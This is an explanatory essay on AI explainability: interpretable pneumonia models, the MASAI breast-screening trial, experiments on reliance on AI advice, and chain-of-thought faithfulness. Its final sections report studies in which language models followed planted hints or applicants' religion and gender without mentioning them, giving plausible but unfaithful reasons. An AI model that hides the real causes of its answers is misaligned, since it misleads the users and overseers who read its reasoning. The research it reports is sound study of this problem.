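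The left side is the log odds of death, which can be any number, unlike a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. The constant *β*₀ sets the average risk. Each *x* is one fact about the patient, and each *f* is a curve showing how much that fact adds to or subtracts from the log odds. In logistic regression every *f* is a straight line, but here it can take whatever shape the data support. The program builds each curve from many small decision trees that each use a single variable.

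The effect of one variable can depend on another. Cancer, for instance, raised the risk most in the youngest adults. After fitting the single curves, the program ranks all pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error they explain, and adds the best ones. For pneumonia, it added 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Each pair can be shown as a coloured map, so a reader can view the whole model in 56 pictures.

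The readable models had the highest AUC of the five that Caruana and colleagues tested on the pneumonia data.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with 10 pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but they show that on these data the researchers did not have to give up accuracy to get a model they could read.

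The model predicts a patient's risk of death by adding points to a starting score of −2.20, which corresponds to an average risk of 10 per cent. For a patient of 86, the age curve adds 0.35. If the points for the patient's other characteristics cancel out, the total is −1.85, which is a 14 per cent risk. If the patient also has asthma and the asthma graph subtracts 0.5 (an invented figure), the total falls to −2.35 and the risk to 9 per cent. A doctor who looks at the asthma graph will see that asthma lowers the predicted risk when it should raise it.

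She can repair it without retraining the model. Setting the asthma graph to zero brings the patient's risk back to 14 per cent, and redrawing it at +0.5 raises the risk to 21 per cent. Because the program centres every graph so that its average contribution is zero, removing one does not shift the model's predictions overall. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less safe, since related facts such as wheezing could then account for part of its effect.

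The doctor knows that the asthma graph should go up, but she cannot use the records to work out how far, because they contain no asthma patients who stayed at home. The corrected figure is her own estimate, and its accuracy is unknown.

The graphs also revealed problems with other predictors. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more intensive treatment. Nobody on the original project seems to have noticed these patterns in the 1990s, even though it had readable models, whose rule sets contained about 200 rules on average. A readable model helps only if someone reads it carefully and knows enough to be surprised. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed, and an equally false rule that agreed with medical opinion would probably have gone unnoticed.

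### Should doctors insist on a model they can read?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain black boxes after the fact. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, cites her claim that such explanations "must be wrong" because they misrepresent how the model reaches its output. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary. Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables, and the pneumonia results support her. Her position is harder to apply to images, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor, so a curve for each pixel would explain nothing.

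The philosopher Alex John London replied in 2019 that medicine has never held its treatments to this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. They had good reason to use both because patients got better. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where causes are poorly understood, careful testing of results should come before explanation, and that always preferring simpler models to more accurate ones could lead to deaths. His view resembles computational reliabilism, but he is more specific about the tests. He wants developers to name the exact decision a system is for and then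 compare the system with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes.

London also interprets the asthma case differently. He thinks the model correctly predicted deaths under standard care, and the mistake was to assume that this prediction could show who needed to be hospitalized. He recommends validating a system for the decision it will inform. He adds that interpretable models can also mislead, because people may assume that a plausible curve shows cause and effect and act on it.

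He is right that the fault was a poor match between the data and the decision. But his remedy, a trial, would have exposed the asthma problem only by sending asthma patients home, and some of them might have died. The researchers rejected the neural networks because they were choosing a model for a trial. Reading the model first took little effort and exposed the danger before any patient faced it. Drug developers likewise test a compound in the laboratory before they give it to people, even if they don't know how it works. This is a strong argument for inspecting models before a trial, but it does not show that a doctor must understand a model that has already done well in one.

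Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard object in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022) that a system's benefits depend on what doctors and patients do with its outputs, so a more accurate black box may do less good than a model they can interpret. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations improve people's decisions. London's trials would also capture this effect if they measure patients' health and not just the system's accuracy.

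Holm makes a different objection, which trials cannot answer. If a well-tested system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts, and she asks why this is better than a less drastic operation, her doctor can only say that the system is usually right. The doctor may have good reason to believe the recommendation, but the patient cannot weigh it against what matters to her. Holm concludes that explanations are necessary when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, but accepts that proven accuracy may be enough in other cases.

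### Evidence from a breast screening trial

Breast screening is a good test of London's position, because the AI system reads images and radiologists cannot follow its calculations. Sweden's MASAI trial compared two ways of reading mammograms. In the standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other.

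The most important outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. If the AI system led radiologists to overlook dangerous tumours, more of these cancers should appear in its group. The pneumonia researchers had no such information because their records could not show what happened to patients who were sent home. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the results after two years of follow-up. The case counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

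| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Chance could easily explain the difference in the first row, which the university describes as 12 per cent fewer interval cancers. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial supports a more modest conclusion, that AI-supported reading was no worse by the standard its designers had set beforehand, which was to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more. That result is valuable because the AI system also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

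The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, yet the 76 extra detections came with only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra tumours would probably have been found at a later screening, so the AI system helped radiologists find them earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those does not benefit the patient. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell these two kinds of tumour apart, and the published results do not show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

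Even so, a Swedish screening service has good reason to adopt this method without an explanation of the risk scores. A held-out test could have shown that the scores matched past diagnoses, but not what would happen once radiologists saw the scores and half as many of them read each low-risk image. Some might have relaxed when the score was low, while others might have ignored the marks. The trial's result reflected all these reactions because it compared what happened to women under the two methods. Random assignment made the groups alike in other respects, so any difference in outcomes too large to be chance would have been due to the method.

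The result supports using the AI system together with radiologists, but does not show that the system could safely read mammograms alone. It also comes from one trial in one country. When the results came out, AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results. A clinic with different equipment, less experienced radiologists or a newer version of the software would have to judge whether the result still applied.

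A trial can also miss a fault like the one the asthma rule revealed, because its main result is an average. Suppose a pneumonia model guides the care of 10,000 patients, 400 of whom have asthma. If the model leads doctors to send those 400 home and their death rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent, 60 more of them die. If better decisions save 100 of the other patients, the trial will show 40 fewer deaths overall and the model will look like a success. Researchers can look for such harm by analysing groups separately, as Gommers and colleagues did for women of different ages and breast densities. But they have to know which groups to examine, and with a readable model they could have seen that they should start with asthma patients.

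## Experiments on whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

The pneumonia researchers had time to study their models before any doctor used them. A doctor who gets advice about one patient has less time, but she only has to decide whether that advice is right. Many designers expected explanations to help her, since an explanation that makes no sense should warn her that the advice is wrong. Researchers have tested this idea in dozens of experiments.

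### How experimenters measure reliance

In the standard design, a participant answers a question, sees an AI system's advice and answers again. Some participants see the advice alone and others see it with an explanation. If the first answer matches the advice, the second doesn't show whether the participant relied on it. The informative cases are those where either the participant or the system is right, but not both. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible outcomes, using a scheme that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023.

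| First answer | Advice | Participant keeps her answer | Participant switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Two rates summarise the results. Relative AI reliance is how often a participant switches to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her own answer when only she is right. Ideally both would be 1. Someone who switches 70 per cent of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong, scores 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The rates add up to 1 for anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, so a higher total suggests that a participant can.

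Accuracy can rise while discernment falls. Suppose the advice is right and the participant is wrong in 30 cases, and the participant is right and the advice is wrong in 10. Without explanations, she switches to the advice in 20 of the 30 and 5 of the 10, which gives her 25 right answers. With explanations, she switches in 25 of the 30 and 8 of the 10, which gives her 27. But the sum of her rates of accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice drops from 1.17 to 1.03.

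These outcomes do not quite match the distinction between warranted and unwarranted acceptance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a system giving the same advice on two identical loan applications, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Accepting the advice is then classed as appropriate in one case and as overreliance in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge the user's strategy by asking whether she had reason to expect the system to do better than she would, which is close to the acceptance threshold described earlier. A single case of overreliance may be bad luck, so rates over many cases are more informative.

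Schemmer and colleagues tested their scheme on deceptive hotel reviews, which people find hard to spot. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) describes a standard set of 1,600 reviews, half of them genuine and half by paid writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website. It cites a study in which people working alone got at most 62 per cent right, while a simple program got about 87 per cent.

The advice in Schemmer's experiment was 86 per cent accurate, and participants earned more for each correct answer. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reports that when participants disagreed with the advice, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. He also reports that participants were 55.5 per cent accurate without the advice and 53.9 per cent accurate with it. This drop is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because switching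 to such accurate advice even 28 per cent of the time should have raised accuracy, unless participants mostly switched when the advice was wrong. The 72 per cent figure is clearer evidence of underreliance than the drop in accuracy.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants who saw explanations of which features had influenced the system adopted correct advice more often and rejected wrong advice as often as before.

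### Explanations that made people agree

In many early experiments, the AI system was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it improved their results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) instead used questions on which the system was about as accurate as people. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the system's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the system, and for logic questions it was a short written argument.

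On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the system 84 per cent. People who saw the system's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent. Researchers call this complementary performance, because people and the system together did better than either alone. People who also saw highlighted words reached 88 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other tasks either.

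The averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, participants who saw an explanation did better than those who didn't when the system was right, and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the system's mistakes there, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

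Better explanations did not solve the problem. On the review tasks, highlights chosen by a human expert worked no better than the system's own. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote supporting arguments for every option in a similar style, so wrong advice did not come with a visibly bad argument. The researchers also tried showing arguments for two answers whenever the system was unsure. Participants then agreed with the system's uncertain answers less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

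Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people were not really reading the explanations and took their presence as a sign of competence. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. To make people think, the researchers had some participants answer before they saw the advice, made others wait 30 seconds for it, and showed it to a third group only on request.

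Participants in these three groups accepted less wrong advice than those who saw the advice and explanation immediately, but they still accepted some when they would have done better without it. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so a hospital that introduced such a design might help its most reflective doctors more than the others.

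### Making advice cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) point out that Buçinca's designs also made people accept correct advice less often. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and they doubt that overreliance is simply a failure to think. In most experiments, they say, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

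They tested this account with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated system named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the system's route drawn on the maze. When the system was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In the first of five experiments, with 340 participants, the drawn route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Participants could solve a small maze almost as quickly as they could check the route, but solving a large one took much longer than checking the route. In the later experiments, participants overrelied less when explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers earned more money.

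A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Let a right answer be worth 1, and suppose that a participant who solves the maze herself always succeeds but that doing so takes effort *s*, measured on the same scale. Checking the system's route takes effort *v*. She will find a mistake 20 per cent of the time and must then solve the maze too. The value of checking is therefore 1 − *v* − 0.2*s*, compared with 1 − *s* for solving the maze without checking the route and 0.8 for accepting the advice unchecked.

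| | Accept unchecked | Solve alone | Check the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, drawn route (*s* = 0.05, *v* = 0.05) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Large maze, drawn route (*s* = 0.50, *v* = 0.05) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Large maze, route in words (*s* = 0.50, *v* = 0.30) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

In the small maze, her best choice is to ignore the system. In the large one, the drawn route makes the advice worth checking, but a list of directions ("left, up, right") takes too much effort to follow, so she accepts the advice unchecked. If a right answer were worth 3 instead of 1, she would check even the list, because checking would be worth 2.6 and accepting would be worth 2.4.

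Mazes are an unusually favourable test of whether explanations help, because every wrong answer came with a route that went through a wall. The explanation for a wrong diagnosis may contain only true statements, so checking those statements would not reveal the error.

Fok and Weld generalize from this difference, arguing that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. They compare the maze to problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If a system says that Einstein was born in Ulm and shows a supporting passage from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. But if the system labels a film review positive and highlights the words "special effects wowed me", she still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

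Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the system did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not do better, and in the remaining three it did, but it did just as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, so the table is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. Schemmer's study of hotel reviews also suggests that an explanation can help somewhat even when it doesn't establish whether the answer is right.

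A user who can verify an AI system's answer has excellent reason to accept it, even if the system is unreliable. Suppose that a system is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let a user recognise every correct answer. If she is right 80 per cent of the time alone, she can accept the system's correct answers and work out the rest herself, and she will be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent of the time.

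An explanation can help people check an answer without being faithful. A route through the maze proves that the exit is reachable even if the system found the exit some other way. A faithful explanation, meanwhile, may not help with checking. A doctor could not confirm a diagnosis by reading the MYCIN rule behind it without already knowing whether the rule was sound. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions and accept that explanations can help people find faults in a model, as the asthma graph did.

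### Too much reliance or reliance in the wrong places

A participant may accept too much advice overall, or accept about the right amount but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the loss from each error separately by comparing her with a decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

Suppose a participant and a system disagree in 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. The system is right 90 per cent of the time in a first group of 50 cases and 30 per cent of the time in a second group of 50. The ideal decision-maker can tell which group a case belongs to. The participant accepts the system's advice in 60 cases, 40 from the first group and 20 from the second.

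| Whose choices | Advice accepted | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always accepts | 100 | 60 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 50 | 80 |
| Ideal decision-maker who has to accept 60 times | 60 | 76 |
| Participant | 60 | 64 |

She would get 60 right answers by always accepting the advice, and choosing well between the two answers could add 20 more. She loses 4 of those 20 by accepting advice 60 times instead of 50, a reliance loss of 4/20, or 0.2. She loses another 12 by accepting it in the wrong cases, a discrimination loss of 12/20, or 0.6.

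Guo and colleagues applied this method to the logic questions from Bansal's experiment. Participants accepted the system's advice too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from failing to tell which advice to accept, so a warning that only made them more sceptical would have done little good.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker could know. Guo and colleagues mainly estimated this from the same data they were analysing, which exaggerates what such a decision-maker could have worked out in advance. They repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions.

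Their method also shows when an experiment cannot answer the question. In an earlier hotel review study by Lai and Tan, the system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by adding their judgements to its advice. No explanation could therefore have helped people and the system together do much better than the system alone.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

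Mishra and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI systems did worse than the better of the two alone. In many experiments, people still did better with AI than without it, but the system alone would have done even better.

Most of those experiments used simulated systems or systems much weaker than current ones. Mishra and colleagues used GPT-5.1 in an experiment published in November 2026. Their 240 participants judged whether used cars in German advertisements were reasonably priced. The model gave an overall verdict based on the photographs and the technical details together. Some participants also saw separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the details, and some saw written explanations. The researchers selected the advertisements so that the overall verdict was right 75 per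 cent of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Participants answered only once, so the results show how often they followed the advice but not whether it changed their minds.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 62% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 64% | 72% | 40% |
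| All verdicts, explained | 67% | 77% | 35% |

Explanations produced a small but statistically significant rise in correct decisions. Participants followed more of the right advice but did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. The last two columns of the table add up to 112 per cent both for participants who saw the least information and for those who saw the most, so extra information made people more willing to agree but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Every group scored below the 75 per cent they would have got by accepting every verdict.

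Seeing the separate verdicts made almost no difference unless they agreed. When they did, participants followed right advice 80 per cent of the time, up from 71, and rejected wrong advice 25 per cent of the time, down from 38. They seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation. But both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice, and the experiment was designed so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.

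Other experiments with language models fit Fok and Weld's claim fairly well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes one in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources and visible inconsistencies in wrong explanations were associated with less overreliance. Readers can check a source or notice an inconsistency themselves. In another experiment, with 400 participants, general disclaimers and highlighting of uncertain words reduced overreliance in some cases but generally did not make reliance more appropriate.

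*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, October 2026) found that explanations had no clear effect on how many suggestions people accepted. In the study, 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers, were asked to accept or decline suggested changes to a shift plan. They accepted an average of 4.44 out of six suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them. The explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

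Eye-tracking glasses did show that, with explanations, participants spent less of their viewing time on the shift plan (a median of 64 per cent, down from 71 per cent) and more on the advice. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that participants had less need to check the plan. Checking it less would save time if the suggestions were good, but the plan is where a bad suggestion would show up. The study did not measure whether the accepted suggestions were good, and 16 participants are too few to rule out a moderate effect on acceptance. The study is compatible with the earlier findings but adds little support to them.

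### Explaining the decision instead of the system

More accurate advice can lead to worse decisions. Buijsman describes a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests they had stopped looking for the system's mistakes.

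Buijsman uses such results against philosophers, including London as well as Durán and Jongsma, who think that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation. He does not dispute that reliability can justify a belief, but he questions whether it is enough to justify using an opaque system for high-stakes decisions. He argues that if good results are what matter, the system's accuracy cannot settle the question, because people make the final decisions and may follow bad advice or ignore good advice. Institutions also have to correct mistakes afterwards. An applicant who has been refused a benefit can correct a wrong date of birth if she can see her data, but she cannot challenge the reasoning behind the refusal unless someone tells her what it was.

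He admits that current explanations of AI systems have seldom improved reliance, and he thinks this is because they have not given people real understanding. He therefore proposes that people should be able to explain the decision, even if nobody can explain the system. In practice, this means avoiding systems that recommend the very decision a person has to make, and giving AI other work:

- **Sepsis.** A system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them. The doctor makes the diagnosis from test results that she understands.
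- **Breast screening.** A radiologist and an AI system examine each mammogram independently, and a woman has further tests if either finds something suspicious.
- **Insurance.** A system pays straightforward claims automatically. An employee examines all the others without its advice and can give reasons for any refusal.

The best objection, which Buijsman partly concedes, is that an argument from results gives no reason to reject an opaque system if people make better decisions with it than with the alternatives. Radiologists in the MASAI trial saw the AI system's marks and risk scores, which is the kind of close involvement he warns against, and the results still supported using the system. His argument therefore counts against relying on a system's accuracy alone, but not against relying on a good trial of people using the system.

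He also argues, without relying on results, that people should be able to understand and contest decisions that shape their lives, even when those decisions are good. But his proposal only partly achieves this, because a person can explain a decision fully without revealing how the system influenced it. If the sepsis system fails to suggest the test that would have revealed an infection, the doctor can still justify her diagnosis from the tests she ran. Neither she nor the patient will learn from that explanation that a test was missing.

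## Whether a model's written reasoning shows why it answered

The explanations in most of those experiments were a few highlighted words or a short argument, but many language models now produce much longer ones. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it gives an answer. To find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm, it might use Pythagoras' theorem to get the third side, 13 cm, and then add the sides to get 30 cm. Readers naturally take these steps as the grounds for the answer, because the steps lead up to it and models often solve more problems when they write them out.

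A model's written reasoning can influence its answer, because a language model calculates each new word from all the text before it. But that text includes the user's question, so something in the question can also affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Unlike the expert system MYCIN, which displayed the rules it had used, a language model may write a chain of thought that leaves out what produced its answer.

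An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with research by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a memorised table, with entries such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". But when it explained how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding column by column and carrying the one. That explanation shows that 95 is the correct answer, but it leaves out the table.

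Barez and colleagues require the steps of a faithful explanation to affect the answer and include all its important causes. The explanation does not have to record every calculation. They also want the steps to be logically sound, but a model can faithfully report bad reasoning, so soundness is better treated as a separate question. Many researchers assume that explanations are faithful. GPT-4o classified a sample of 1,000 papers involving chains of thought, and about 22 per cent relied on the text as an account of the model's internal reasoning.

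### The hint experiment

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent. The models' explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

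Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a later form of the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. One hint attributes that option to a Stanford professor, and another places it in a fake answer key.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
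4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge relying on the hint.

The third step matters most. If the answer changes when only the hint is added, the hint very probably caused the change, and a text that doesn't mention the hint has left out a cause. Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint across 35,856 hinted runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the text included an acknowledgement of the hint in 7,161 of those, or 70 per cent.

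The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues. Young reports its figures alongside his own.

| Model | Experiment | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic, 2025 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young, 2026 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young, 2026 | 90% |
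| Qwen3.5-27B | Young, 2026 | 68% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young, 2026 | 40% |

The two results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the rate depends on the experiment. Young's hints were more explicit, and he suggests that the model may have changed between the studies. The rate also depends on what counts as acknowledgement, which another language model judged in both studies. When Young used a different method to classify the same texts, the rate rose from 70 to 83 per cent overall and from 54 to 97 per cent for the professor hint.

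Redwood Research's *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) reports that all 30 models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 series, followed some wrong hints. Anthropic had suggested in reports on some of its 2025 models that hint-based tests no longer worked because the models rarely used the hints. Newer Claude models did follow wrong hints less often than the older ones Anthropic had tested. The GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often and rarely mentioned them. All 30 models were also less likely to mention a hint when it was right, so they were most likely to use a hint without saying so when this did least harm to accuracy. An automated research system ran these experiments, and the person who designed them was about 85 per cent confident in the basic conclusions.

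For many of the newer models, Redwood could judge only a summary of the reasoning, because the companies do not release the full text. Many users read even less. In the companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. In 55 per cent of the cases where a model had followed a hint, such words appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer. Only a third of the answers contained them. A word search is crude, since "source" or "pattern" can appear for other reasons, but a user who reads only the answer clearly misses much of what the longer text contains.

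### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still report other real causes of the answer. They took chains of thought that failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases, so the original chains of thought had contributed to those answers. They also had models write many chains of thought for the same question. With the professor hint, one small model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts.

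They are right that omission does not make a text worthless, but the second result does little to help a user, who normally sees only one text. If each text had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 texts would mention it about nine times in ten. Extra attempts made little difference with the other hints they tried.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gave models mathematics problems they could not solve unaided, together with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required several steps of working. The models often failed to mention the simple clues. But among 21,272 cases in which a model needed to write out steps to use the clue, METR found only three in which the text may have neither shown those steps nor mentioned the clue.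 METR had prompted the models to use the clues, which could have made them mention the clues more often. Still, the result suggests that a chain of thought is more informative about work the model could not do without it than about influences that need no working out.

### An argument the user can check

As with the routes drawn on the mazes, a user can check the triangle calculation even if the model found the answer some other way. If a misleading hint had led it to write that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, she would find the mistake by adding the numbers. To check a derivation, she needs to know only what supports the answer, not what caused it, because the premises guarantee the conclusion however the model reached it.

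A derivation can give a user reason to accept an answer only if she can follow it and does so. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to write more faithful reasoning, gives an example in which seven versions of a model first solved a number puzzle correctly, then switched to a wrong answer because of a hint. Most of them justified the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. A reader could find the flaw by checking the justification, but if she only noticed that it was detailed, she would be worse off than if she had seen no reasoning.

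Most arguments outside mathematics offer no such guarantee, because they can mislead by what they leave out. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show how a hint can affect what a model's reasoning includes. They took 40 chains of thought that had reached a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and gave the same model the opening sentences of each, without the hint. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. They conclude that the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. A reader might therefore be unable to trace the answer to one bad step.

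### A judgement about a job applicant

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, saying that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved the other, saying that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason, and a loan officer who saw only one of them would probably have found it reasonable. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the sentence about religion changed the decision, only about 12 per cent of the responses cited religion.

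The same researchers also found that five of the seven models they tested were more likely to interview a job candidate with a woman's name or pronouns, usually by about three to five percentage points, without giving gender as a reason. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found differences by race and gender of up to 12 points when they added realistic details about the employer, although the models' written reasons sounded neutral.

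Checking the argument for rejecting an applicant does not show that the decision was fair, because an employer can make a respectable case for rejecting almost anyone. The applicant is entitled to a decision that does not depend on her sex or race, and we can't tell whether it did without knowing what caused it. METR's finding is a further reason for caution, because a name can influence a model without any written reasoning.

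An employer also cannot correct the result with a fixed adjustment. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models, most of them older, estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. The male versions got estimates 1 to 3 per cent higher on average, partly because the researchers had also added stereotyped descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias in screening changed direction between generations of models.

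The employer can find out more by changing only the name on many résumés and running the model again. This applies the hint experiment to her own decisions and gives her evidence about their causes that she cannot get from reading the model's reasons. However, it tests only the characteristics she thinks to vary.

### Are human explanations any better?

The forum post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* compares models to people, who also give reasons that were not the real causes of their choices. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and strongly preferred the pair on the right. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them. Turpin's models did no worse than these shoppers, since they also favoured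 a position without mentioning it.

The evidence about people is mixed, though. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) cites newer studies in which people reported fairly accurately how much weight they had given different features of an option. More importantly, the comparison with people does not show that an employer should accept a model's stated reasons, because there is good evidence against accepting a recruiter's. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 job applications in which distinctively Black names reduced the rate at which employers contacted applicants by 2.1 percentage points, though the employers might all have been able to give respectable reasons for their decisions.

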